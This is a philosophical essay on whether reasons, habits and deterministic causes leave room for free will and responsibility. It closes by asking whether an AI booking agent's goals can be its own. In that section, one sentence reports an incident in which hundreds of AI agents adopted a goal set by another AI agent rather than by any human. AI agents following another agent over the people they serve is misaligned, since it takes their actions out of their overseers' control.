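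The jay's nerves now connect C to turning away because C indicated something that made the jay ill. If the orange butterflies in its wood had been harmless, this connection would not have formed. So what C indicated helps to explain why C now controls the movement. Unlike smoke, C also has a job, which is to register the nasty butterflies, and it can do this job badly. If a harmless butterfly with similar markings lands nearby, C will occur and the jay will mistakenly turn away from a good meal.

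Dretske treats desires similarly. Roughly, a desire for something is an inner state that makes getting it rewarding, so the creature learns to do what brings it about. A creature acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together produce a movement because of what the desire and belief are about.

On this account, a moth that dives when it hears a bat is not acting for a reason if the reflex is inborn. Natural selection may explain why there are moths with this reflex, but nothing in this moth's own life connected the sound to the dive because of what the sound indicated. The jay's life did contain something like this. Gurdjieff and Ouspensky thought that stored associations make people machines, but if Dretske is right, storing associations is how a machine can come to have reasons.

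The obvious objection is that all this happened in the past. Today the jay's nerves connect C to its movements, and C's electrical properties are enough to make the jay turn away. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to create an exact duplicate of the jay, the duplicate would turn away from a monarch just as quickly, even though it had never seen a butterfly. So what C indicated in the past seems to have no effect on what the jay does now.

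Dretske answers by separating two things we might want to explain. When someone presses a doorbell, the press explains why the bell rang just then. The wiring, which an electrician installed last year, explains why pressing the button rings a bell rather than opening the door. Dretske calls the press a triggering cause and the wiring a structuring cause. The sight of the monarch triggers the jay's movement. What C indicated in the past explains why C leads to that movement rather than another, and Dretske says we are asking for this second kind of explanation when we ask for the jay's reason.

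The answer partly succeeds. If orange butterflies had always been harmless, the jay would not be turning away now, so what C indicated makes a difference to its behaviour today. The soprano's words made no such difference to the glass, because different words would have broken it too. What C indicated can make a difference even though its effect passes through the jay's present wiring. Similarly, Nora's key works because a locksmith cut it to fit, even though it opens the door by its shape and a piece of metal that had this shape by accident would open it too.

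But the objection is right that nothing inside the jay today distinguishes it from its duplicate. So if the duplicate has no reasons, the difference between having reasons and lacking them lies wholly in the past. Dretske was willing to accept consequences of this kind. Many people find them hard to believe, especially if the duplicate is a copy of a person and still talks sensibly about why she wants to catch a train.

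It is also unclear how Dretske's account applies to someone who learns by being told. The students in Málaga read once that gold had become worthless. They had no history in which a brain state came to stop their pressing because it indicated this. Dretske could say that they had learned earlier what "gold" and "money" mean and combined these ideas into a new belief. This is reasonable, but then learning by association explains only the parts of the belief, and a set of bare links does not give the students a way to combine them.

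Habits show another limit. If Nora reaches for her buzzing phone out of habit, the link between the buzz and the reaching formed because of what the buzz used to indicate, but no present desire plays a part. By Dretske's own standard, she has at most half of a reason. So a history of association can give a creature reasons, but a particular association may keep producing behavior after the reason is gone.

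### Where is the person in all this?

The defenders of reasons discussed so far argue that beliefs and desires can cause movements. J. David Velleman thinks this leaves out the person who acts. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he objects that in the standard account desires cause an intention and the intention causes a movement, while the person is only the place where these events occur.

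Davidson already knew that having the right causes is not always enough to make a movement intentional. He described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but not in the right way, so he did not let the other man fall on purpose. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way is.

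Velleman gives a more ordinary example than the trembling hand. A man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks annoy him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had built up over several weeks into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision made his replies sharp. His desires led to an intention, and the intention shaped what he said. Yet he may well feel that the decision produced his words and that he himself took no part.

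Some philosophers respond that an agent is a special kind of cause, in addition to the events in them. Velleman wants to avoid this view because he doesn't think it fits what we know about the world. He asks instead what an agent does when they act, and whether something in their mind could do it. He answers that an agent considers their conflicting motives and adds their own support to some of them.

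Velleman thinks the desire to act in accordance with reasons can play this part, because it is the one motive nobody can step back from. An agent can always step back from an ordinary desire and ask whether to act on it. But if Nora asked whether to follow her desire to act in accordance with reasons, she would be looking for a reason, so that desire would already be moving her. When she is tempted to stay at home but decides to meet the train, this motive adds its force to her wish to see her sister, since that is the better reason. Velleman says we can then count what the motive contributes as Nora's own contribution.

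One could reasonably object that a further desire shouldn't make such a difference. If the man's resentment was only something going on in him, then so is his desire to act for reasons. Velleman would reply that there is nothing else to look for. If something in Nora weighs her motives and backs the one with the best reasons, then she has weighed them, just as a committee has decided when its members have voted. I suspect this won't satisfy people who hoped to find something more.

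People don't seem to spend much of the day wanting to act in accordance with reasons, which is a more practical difficulty for Velleman's account. His more modest description of the motive in *Practical Reflection* (1989) helps. There he suggests that people want to know what they are doing as they do it. He imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why, and who stops until he remembers. Most people have had a similar lapse, such as forgetting why they went into the kitchen. If only a cue had set them moving, it is hard to see why forgetting their purpose would stop them.

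On Velleman's account, it matters whether people know what is moving them. The man who lost his friend did not know, and neither did the people in Mazar and Wood's experiment, so they could not ask whether what moved them was a good reason. A person who finds out can ask, and the answer may change what they do next time.

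## Whether being formed by outside causes removes freedom

Nora is driving to the station when her phone buzzes. She thinks her sister may be writing to say the train is late, sees the road is empty and picks up the phone. While she is reading, a cyclist comes out of a side street and she knocks him off his bike. Nora acted for a reason. But her affection for her sister, her impatience and her trust in her own driving all go back to genes and experiences she did not choose, and if that excuses her, it seems to excuse everybody.

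### Could she have left the phone alone?

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known argument that determinism would leave Nora no choice. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* gives a short version. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do. Neither the past nor the laws are up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either.

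Van Inwagen also set the argument out formally. Let N*p* mean that *p* is true and nobody has ever had a choice about it. Let P describe the world a million years ago, L the laws of nature, and R Nora's reach for the phone. He uses two rules. The first is that nobody has a choice about what is necessarily true. The second is that N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*) together imply N*q*. If Nora can do nothing about the snow, and nothing about the fact that snow stops the trains, she can do nothing about the trains stopping. The argument then runs:

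1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, so is R. (This is determinism.)
2. So necessarily, if P, then if L then R.
3. N(if P, then if L then R), by the first rule.
4. NP, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. So N(if L then R), by the second rule.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. So NR, by the second rule again.

On one reading, the rules fail. Suppose a coin stays in Nora's pocket all day. Because she can't control how a coin falls, she could not have made it land heads, and she could not have made it land tails. So she had no choice about its not landing heads, and none about its not landing tails. The rules then imply that she had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But she did have a choice about that, because she could have tossed the coin.

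The usual repair is to say that people have a choice about something if they could have done anything that *might* have made it false. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so the counterexample no longer works. The drawback is that steps 4 and 6 become stronger claims, because they now mean that nobody could do anything that might have gone with a different past or different laws. *A Strengthening* shows that only one of these two steps needs to be stronger. The argument can therefore be made valid, and compatibilists have to reject a premise.

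David Lewis rejected the claim about the laws in 1981. He accepted that if Nora had left the phone alone in a deterministic world, some actual law would have been broken, probably by a tiny event in her brain just beforehand. He also accepted that nobody can do something that breaks a law of nature or causes one to be broken. But he argued that people may still be able to do an ordinary thing, such as leaving a phone alone, that would have happened only if a law had been broken first. Lewis thought the argument works only if people lack this ability, and that it gives us no reason to think they lack it.

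Many incompatibilists find this too convenient, because the laws did hold, and given the laws and the past, Nora was always going to reach for the phone. Whether that settles what she could have done depends on what we hold fixed when we say "could". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a native Estonian speaker who doesn't know Finnish but would learn it quickly. She can speak Finnish in the sense that she has the aptitude for it, but not in the sense that she knows it now. Similarly, perhaps Nora could have left the phone alone given her sound mind and working arms, but not given the position of every atom. Van Inwagen denies that the two sides are just using "can" differently. He says they both mean what ordinary people mean when deciding what to do, so one side must be wrong.

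List has a different way to find alternatives in a deterministic world. He describes people in terms of their beliefs, wants and options, and many physical states can fit the same description. Suppose four states of Nora's brain, *a* to *d*, would all count as hearing the buzz, wanting news of the train and knowing that it is dangerous to read while driving. Under the laws of physics, *a* and *b* lead to her reaching for the phone, while *c* and *d* lead to her leaving it alone. Each brain state has only one possible future, but Nora's state as an agent is consistent with both actions. List calls these agential possibilities, and he argues that we have to assume them whenever we explain a choice. For example, a political scientist who explains why somebody voted for one party assumes that the person could have voted for another.

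An incompatibilist will answer that Nora's brain was in state *a*, from which she could only reach. List can reply that a description in terms of *a* is no longer about an agent. That seems right about how social scientists use "could", but it doesn't show why we should ignore the finer description when deciding whether Nora deserves to suffer for what she did, especially as she had no control over whether her brain was in *a* or *c*.

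### Does blame need an alternative?

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt tried to show that a person can be responsible for an action even if he could not have done otherwise. He imagined that Jones decides to do something for his own reasons and does it. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black also wants him to do it, and will take control of his brain if he seems about to decide otherwise. Black never has to act. Jones seems just as responsible as he would be without Black, but it also seems that he could not have done anything else.

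The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Black could take away Jones's ability to decide otherwise but never does, just as a door stays unlocked while a guard stands ready to lock it. Defenders of Frankfurt can reply that a prisoner isn't free to leave if the door will always be locked by the time he reaches it. But the prisoner can still start walking towards the door, and many incompatibilists think Jones's power to begin deciding otherwise is enough of an alternative to matter. Philosophers have built more elaborate versions of the story for over fifty years without agreeing on this.

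Frankfurt changed what compatibilists defend. Many now claim only that people can be responsible if determinism is true, and say little about whether people could have done otherwise. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, yet the encyclopedia reports a growing consensus that people could *not* do otherwise in a deterministic world. Both can be true if many of those compatibilists had responsibility in mind rather than the ability to do otherwise.

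### Responsible for being who she is

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, offers an argument against responsibility that doesn't depend on determinism. Applied to Nora, it goes roughly like this:

1. When Nora acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for what she is like, at least in some important respects.
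3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. But she could make such a choice only by relying on preferences and values she already had.
5. So she must also be truly responsible for those, which means that she chose them on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on without end.

Strawson argues that nobody is truly responsible for anything, because true responsibility would require completing an infinite series of choices. He accepts that people can change. If a friend's accident made Nora resolve to drive more carefully, she might well succeed. But whether the accident moved her, and how well she kept her resolution, would depend on what she was already like. Random events might also alter her character, but she wouldn't be responsible for those either.

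Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would at least make it intelligible to punish someone justly with eternal torment in hell. He thinks most of us, religious or not, believe we have it because of how ordinary choices feel. If you are about to spend your last ten-pound note on a cake and someone outside the shop is shaking a tin for Oxfam, what you do next seems completely up to you. Strawson says this feeling survives even when you accept his argument.

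The lawyer Clarence Darrow used a simpler version of this argument in 1924 to defend two wealthy teenagers who had murdered a boy. He told the court that one of them was not his own father or mother and had not made himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we do make ourselves in the ordinary sense in which we plant gardens and write books. Nobody makes these things from scratch, but we still hold a cook responsible for her soup even though she didn't create the ingredients. Strawson would say that this ordinary kind of making is too weak to justify punishment. But then the second step of the argument needs defending, because it makes responsibility for an act depend on responsibility for one's self.

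Strawson thinks people already half accept this step. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, finds common sense more divided. When we learn that a cruel man had a terrible childhood, we may blame him less, which fits Strawson's requirement. But we don't usually stop blaming him, and we admire kind people without first asking whether they chose to be kind. Hartman argues that this ambivalence undermines Strawson's case for the requirement, and he seems right that ordinary opinion can't settle the matter in Strawson's favour. Strawson's argument does show that a certain kind of responsibility is impossible, but it is less clear that Nora needs that kind to deserve a driving ban.

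The biologist Robert Sapolsky reaches Strawson's conclusion through science in *Determined* (2023). He traces an action from the neurons that fired a second earlier back to the person's hormones that day, their adolescence, their childhood, the womb, their genes and the culture of their ancestors. He challenges believers in free will to find a neuron whose activity doesn't depend on this history. Since they can't, he thinks that nobody deserves blame or praise, and that we should restrain dangerous people without condemning them, much as we quarantine infectious people.

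Sapolsky has far better evidence than the writers who called people automata in earlier centuries, but much of it shows only that something made an action more likely, not that it determined the action. A bigger problem is that he assumes a free choice would have to come from outside a person's biological history, and few compatibilists believe in such choices. List says that free will would be impossible if it required control over everything that had shaped us, but that judges never ask for this. They ask, for example, whether the defendant was sleepwalking or acting under a compulsion. Sapolsky can reply that the law should ask for more, but that is a claim about justice, and more facts about neurons won't establish it.

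### Kant's turnspit

Compatibilists have long said that an action is free if its causes lie within the person. Kant called this "a wretched subterfuge" in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He argued that by this standard a thrown stone moves freely while it is in the air, because nothing is pushing it any longer, and so does a clock, because it moves its own hands. If human freedom were no more than that, he wrote, it would be the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork machine for roasting meat.

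Kant knew that people are moved by ideas rather than springs, but he thought this made no difference to their freedom. If a thief's ideas were caused by earlier events, and those events by still earlier ones, then by the time he stole he no longer had any power over what settled the theft. This is very close to van Inwagen's argument. Kant's comparison of such a person to a turnspit adds less than it seems to, because a turnspit keeps turning when the meat is burning, while a person can see a reason to stop. A compatibilist can agree that inner causes are not enough for freedom and require that they also respond to reasons.

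Kant's own solution was that time and causal necessity apply to people only as they appear, not as they are in themselves. On this view, a man's life in time, including the theft, is the appearance of a character that he gives himself outside time. Kant could therefore accept that someone who knew all of a man's motives and circumstances could predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and still say that the man was free. He thought that if time belonged to people as they are in themselves, they would be puppets, or automata like those built by the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, and being conscious would only make them thinking automata.

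Kant drew severe conclusions from this. Some children behave wickedly from an early age despite a good upbringing, and seem to have been born villains. Kant thought we are right to blame them anyway, because their conduct expresses principles they have freely adopted. He also said that a man may blame his offence on bad habits that grew through neglect, but will still reproach himself for it.

Kant admitted that his solution is hard to explain clearly, and that we can't understand how such freedom is possible. He believed in it because we are bound by the moral law, and he thought we ought to have done something only if we could have done it. But the solution has a problem even on its own terms. Kant says that the past that determines a man's action belongs to the character he makes for himself. Nora and her sister have the same grandparents, whose lives helped determine what both sisters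 do. It is hard to see how each sister could have made that past, or, if they did, how the grandparents could have made their own lives.

### What compatibilists ask for instead

If people can't create themselves, a compatibilist has to say what else distinguishes Nora from a turnspit. Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that people, unlike most animals, have wants about their wants. He described two addicts who both want a drug and take it. One hates this desire and wishes it did not move him, while the other is glad to have it. The unwilling addict takes the drug against his will. The willing addict acts on a desire he endorses, and Frankfurt thought this could make him responsible even if he could not have resisted.

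On this view, Nora's freedom depends on whether she wanted her wish for news to move her, not on where either want came from. This is a weakness, because a hypnotist could give her both the wish and her contentment with it. It is also unclear why her want about the wish should count as more her own than the wish itself, since she may never have considered whether to endorse that want.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered both worries in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that Nora is responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own. They use "mechanism" to mean the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation, habit or a drug acting on her brain. To test whether the process responds to reasons, we imagine cases where it still operates but she has different reasons. Through this process, she must be able to recognise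 reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that other people can understand. In at least one of these cases, she must also have sufficient reason to act differently and do so for that reason.

All this can be true of Nora even if determinism is true, because the imagined cases start from different circumstances. The second requirement is perhaps too easy to meet. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a man so afraid of going out that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. This man responds to one reason, but we would hardly blame him for missing a wedding.

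Fischer and Ravizza argue that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. As children grow up, they come to see, based on evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly praise or resent them for what they do. This doesn't require them to choose their character from nothing. Strawson would object that how a child responds to such lessons depends on what the child is already like. Fischer and Ravizza can agree, since they don't claim that taking responsibility gives anyone the kind of responsibility Strawson has in mind.

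The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell defends a stronger kind of freedom in *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that even simple organisms act for their own reasons, because evolution and learning have shaped them to respond to what signals mean for their survival. Nervous systems are also noisy, and he thinks physics leaves open what their smallest parts will do next, which gives the organism as a whole room to settle what happens. Over a lifetime, people use the same power to form habits and commitments, and so shape their own characters.

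Mitchell and Sapolsky agree on much of the biology, but Sapolsky thinks that Nora's history fully determines what she does and leaves nothing for her to decide, while Mitchell thinks that her history is how she came to have reasons. Mitchell has the better account of what organisms are like, but his appeal to indeterminism is weaker. Neurons are unreliable, but nobody has shown that their noise is truly random rather than too complicated to predict. Even if the noise is random and leaves several actions open to Nora, her reasons still have to settle which one she takes, and Strawson would ask where those reasons came from.

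### Professor Plum

The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that no compatibilist account of this kind is enough. He presents four versions of a story in which Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White and does so. The first version is bizarre, and the last is set in ordinary life. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes the first in full, and Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) sets out all four.

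- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by something like radio. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish. They know that he will then decide to kill White, which he would not have done otherwise.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists built Plum and programmed him from the start to reason in a way that is often selfish. They never interfere afterwards, but his selfish reasons cause him to kill White.
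- **Case 3.** Plum is an ordinary human being. Rigorous training by his family and community made his reasoning often selfish, and it leads him to the murder.
- **Case 4.** Plum grows up normally in a world where determinism is true, and he kills White for selfish reasons.

In every case, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed. He endorses his desire to kill White, the desire is not irresistible, and he would have decided differently if he had had different reasons. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then says that nothing relevant changes between one case and the next, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. We would still say Plum was not responsible if a machine that had come together by accident had pressed the button,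 so it doesn't matter that other people are among those factors.

McKenna (2008), in *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, rejects the argument's first step. He insists that if Plum really meets all the conditions in Case 1, we should not conclude that he isn't responsible. This position sounds callous, but it has some merit. If Case 1 is as similar to Case 4 as Pereboom says, we can reason in either direction, and most of us were more confident that ordinary murderers are responsible than that radio-controlled ones are not.

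Philosophers who give soft-line replies accept that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, but they say that something is wrong with him there that isn't wrong with ordinary people. In Pereboom's original version, the neuroscientists could control Plum from moment to moment. Demetriou argued in *The Soft-line Solution* that the case was open to more than one interpretation, and that Pereboom's argument failed rather than compatibilism. If the neuroscientists produce each of Plum's thoughts directly, his thoughts don't lead to one another, and he is hardly an agent. If they leave his thinking intact, it is no longer obvious that he isn't responsible.

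In response, Pereboom changed the case so that it now involves only a single press of a button. He points out that brief outside influences affect us all the time. People behave worse after disappointing news, and they judge others more harshly when there is a bad smell in the room. Compatibilists don't usually say that these people have stopped being agents, or that their reasoning is no longer their own. So Fischer, who thinks Plum's reasoning is not his own in Case 1, would have to explain how the button differs from these everyday influences.

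Pereboom assigns numbers to Plum's induced selfishness to show that Plum can still respond to reasons. In his example, it takes 15 units to guarantee the murder, and extra units are expensive, so the neuroscientists supply exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, so with 15 he would have let White live. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias objected that we imagine the neuroscientists simply turning the machine up, which makes Plum seem trapped in a way that ordinary people are not. Pereboom replied that we can imagine a machine that goes no higher than 15.

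Buckareff defends a new soft-line reply. He compares Case 1 with a story in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and then produces the matching movements in his body. The man's body moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist controls the movements, so many philosophers deny that they are the man's intentional actions. Buckareff thinks the causes of Plum's decision similarly pass through the neuroscientists' intentions, so Plum doesn't really decide anything. An implant that replaced damaged brain tissue would be different, because it would work as part of Plum and have no intentions about what he does.

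This is a good reason to treat some manipulation as worse than ordinary causation, but it probably doesn't apply to Pereboom's latest version. Buckareff describes the neuroscientists as steering Plum's deliberation after it begins, whereas in Pereboom's description they press the button beforehand and then leave him to think. Buckareff also limits his reply to Case 1, so Pereboom could start from Case 2, though fewer people may share his verdict on that case.

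In a story by Mele, a goddess called Diana knows all the laws of nature and the whole state of the universe. She creates a fertilised egg with exactly the make-up needed for the resulting man, Ernie, to judge thirty years later that he should perform a certain act, and to perform it. Nobody interferes with his brain as an adult, and he is sane, reflective and self-controlled. Bert is exactly like him and in the same situation, but had ordinary parents. If Ernie isn't free, it is hard to see how Bert could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we could equally well start with Bert, whom we have the usual reasons to think free, and conclude that Ernie is free too.

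Pereboom accepts that a compatibilist can reject his view of the cases without being irrational. The more he changes Case 1 to leave Plum's agency intact, the more the effect of the neuroscientists' button resembles a bad mood, and we don't normally excuse a murder because of a bad mood. Many people will still feel that the neuroscientists' involvement makes a difference to Plum's responsibility, but this may be partly because it gives them someone else to blame, and blaming the neuroscientists doesn't by itself excuse Plum.

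Even if Pereboom is right, we would lose less than Gurdjieff's remark about machines suggests. Pereboom is concerned with basic desert, which means deserving blame just for having knowingly done wrong, whatever good the blame might do. He thinks it would be unfair to tell a husband who could not control his abusive behaviour that he ought to have controlled it at the time. But it could still be better if he stopped, and we could recommend that he stop, partly because the recommendation may help motivate him. This can work only if he is able to respond to a recommendation.

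### The same reach, from habit and after thought

So far Nora has been deliberating. Now suppose she is on the same road, but her hand goes to the phone as soon as it buzzes, without her thinking of her sister. Determinism may be true in both versions. To apply Fischer and Ravizza's test, we keep the process the same and change her reasons. In the table, we assume that her habit is only a direct link between hearing the buzz and reaching for the phone, and that nothing else in her can interrupt it.

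| What is different | The buzz alone moves her hand | She thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reaches | Reaches |
| She can see a cyclist ahead | Reaches | Leaves the phone |
| Her sister is already in the car | Reaches | Leaves the phone |
| She has promised a passenger not to touch it | Reaches | Leaves the phone |

The Nora who deliberates passes, even if the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that she would reach that day. The Nora whose hand simply moves does not, because the link moves it regardless of cyclists, sisters or promises. Being run by stored associations would therefore threaten responsibility in a way that determinism alone does not, because it would remove the responsiveness that most compatibilists think is enough.

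Strawson's and Pereboom's arguments are about the Nora who thinks first. Strawson says he is interested in actions done for a reason, rather than reflexes or mindless habits, and Plum, the killer in Pereboom's example, deliberates before he acts. The arguments imply that neither Nora deserves blame, but they don't rely on evidence about habits.

Real habits are harder to judge than the bare link in the table. In the laboratory, people often gave a practised response when they had around half a second to respond, but could usually stop themselves when they had longer. If Nora's hand takes two seconds to find the phone and she can see the cyclist the whole time, the process that produced the reach probably includes her ability to stop it, so the process may pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. If the movement is over in half a second, the process probably fails. Fischer and Ravizza don't give a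 precise rule for what belongs to a mechanism, so their account leaves cases in between unclear.

Even when the reach itself fails the test, we may blame Nora for something earlier. She knew that she grabs her phone whenever it buzzes, and she could have put it in the boot before she set off. Kant's man with the bad habits seems to reproach himself in a similar way, for having let them grow. We can blame Nora like this only if she was at some point able to consider her habit and do something about it. A creature made entirely of links from cue to response could never do that. A fine might still weaken its link between buzz and reach, as a shock would in a rat, but the creature could not take the fine as a reason to leave the phone in the boot next time.

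## What would make an AI system's goals its own

Some critics of artificial intelligence think that language models are much like a creature run entirely by stored associations. Suppose Nora asks an AI system to book the cheapest train that will get her to her sister's before noon on Saturday. The system's language model takes in text and produces more text, including commands. Another program carries out these commands, such as one to open a timetable, and adds the results to the text for the model to continue. Engineers call the model and the program together an agent.

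Suppose the system passes over a cheaper train that arrives at 12.20, tries a second website when the first one crashes, and drops the booking when Nora writes that her sister is ill. We would naturally say the system was trying to get her a ticket, but perhaps only Nora and the company that built it had goals.

### Two denials

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) denies that AI systems have agency. Two of his reasons closely resemble reasons people have given for denying that humans have it. One is that a language model only recombines words according to statistical rules, like a "stochastic parrot", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. The other is that people set an AI system's aims from outside.

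The parrot argument starts from how these models learn. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a vast amount of text, and training adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. This describes the task but not how the model does it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for trying to settle what a model can do by saying that it predicts words or multiplies matrices. Someone could write out the whole model as a mathematical function and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

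The same reasoning would wrongly imply that people lack goals and beliefs. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but this doesn't show that Nora visits her sister to reproduce, or that she has no goals. People also learn from statistical patterns and can form beliefs that way, as when a child learns that dinner follows her father's return. Rehak adds that the meaning of words cannot matter to a system that only carries out formal operations on them. But Nora's nerve cells respond only to electrical and chemical signals, so a similar argument would show that meaning cannot matter to her.

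The parrot argument is partly right. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences like "I want to help" because people write them, so such a sentence is much weaker evidence of a want when it comes from a model than when it comes from Nora. List also considers the objection that a model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which is evidence against stable beliefs behind the answers. He replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that belief-like states might arise as a by-product of learning to predict text. Planning a trip from Prague to Toronto pushes people to form accurate beliefs about the world, and a model that has to solve such problems may be under similar pressure.

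Whether a particular model has such states is then an empirical question, and finding information inside the model is not enough to answer it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. So the parrot argument needs evidence that a model contains only links between words, just as the claim that people are run by associations needs evidence about what goes on inside people.

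The second denial has the same form as Mark Twain's argument that people originate nothing because they chose neither their heredity nor their surroundings. But a want can come from outside a person and still be theirs. If Nora's sister talks her into learning Finnish, Nora is the one who then wants to learn it. In one of Pereboom's cases, Professor Plum commits a murder after neuroscientists have programmed him from the start. Philosophers argue about whether he deserves blame, but they mostly take it for granted that he wanted to commit the murder.

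A better version of this denial is that the booking system may have a goal only in the sense that a watch does. A watch is for telling the time, but only people want it to do that. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, accepts this for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, he says, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He also mentions the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal that came from another AI agent and not from any human.

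Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that a system's goals can differ from those of both its makers and its users. Those goals result from its initial training, later reinforcement learning, standing instructions, the user's request and stored memories, and no human fully controls or observes this combination. But that difference isn't enough to show that the system has goals. A watch that runs slow also fails to do what its maker wanted, and we don't conclude from this that the watch has goals.

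A human travel agent is a closer comparison. If he books Nora's ticket, he has the goal of booking it, although she gave him that goal. But he also has his own reasons for doing the job, such as paying his rent, and he could refuse. So a goal can be someone's own in at least two senses. In the weaker sense, something in them directs their actions towards it. In the stronger sense, they have also considered whether to pursue it and would choose to keep it. Rehak points out that engineers who call a machine "autonomous" have usually meant only that it is flexible about the means, while people still determine the goals and rules. Such a machine could have a goal of its own in the weaker sense, which is the sense that most accounts of artificial agency are about.

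### Prediction as evidence of a goal

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use what we know about its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker or evolution designed it to, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as rational. We work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given what it has been able to find out, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

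For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. Nora's booking system seems to qualify. Someone who knows nothing about its weights can predict that it will ignore the 12.20 train and will probably look elsewhere if the site is down. A thermostat also qualifies, but barely, since attributing one "belief" and one "desire" to it makes it only slightly easier to predict.

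Dennett argued that this view doesn't make goals depend on who is looking. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker ordered 500 shares. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't notice that the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements and that the market would have reacted in the same way. But a pattern in behaviour can be real without a goal producing it. Block's machine, which looks up what to say in a huge table, would be as predictable from the intentional stance as Aunt Bertha is.

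List prefers to treat successful prediction as evidence of agency. He says that his driving licence is a sign that he can drive, but isn't what makes him able to. Similarly, if we can explain a system well only by assuming it has beliefs and desires, this is evidence that it has them, just as the success of theories about gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

He is mainly interested in free will, and he sets three conditions for it. A system needs *intentional agency*, the ability to pursue goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It needs *alternative possibilities* to choose from. It also needs *causal control*, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to its actions. He applies the same tests to AI systems as to people, so a deterministic program can still have options in his sense. To check for causal control, we would test whether the booking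 changes when the system represents the task as "after noon" instead of "before noon", but stays the same when the system runs on a different chip.

List does not think that every program with a goal written into it is an agent. He says we can describe a simple chess computer equally well as choosing the move with the highest score or as following a rule that turns each position into the next. The second description does not mention choices, so there is no need to call the computer an agent. Since the same is true of a thermostat, he thinks we should ascribe free will only when an explanation in terms of choices is clearly better.

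This test is weaker than it seems. In principle, someone could write the same kind of rule for Nora, giving the next state for every state of her brain and surroundings. List can reply that nobody could use such a rule in practice, and he says that an AI system may also be too complex to explain without intentions. But then whether we should call something an agent depends partly on how much complexity we can handle, which brings his view closer to Dennett's than he wants.

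### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

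Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for three times in four and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this and wants the cheese will head left. It should also head left if the cheese is still on the right nine times in ten but the ice makes it slip three times in four. Researchers can run such experiments on a system to find out which of its parts make decisions and which outcomes those decisions aim at.

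This definition resembles the belief criterion for animals, which contingency degradation tests by changing what a response achieves, but it is easier to meet. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse discover the change by trial and error over many rounds, so a mouse that learned only by updating stored values could pass. A creature run by stored responses can therefore be an agent under this definition, provided it keeps learning.

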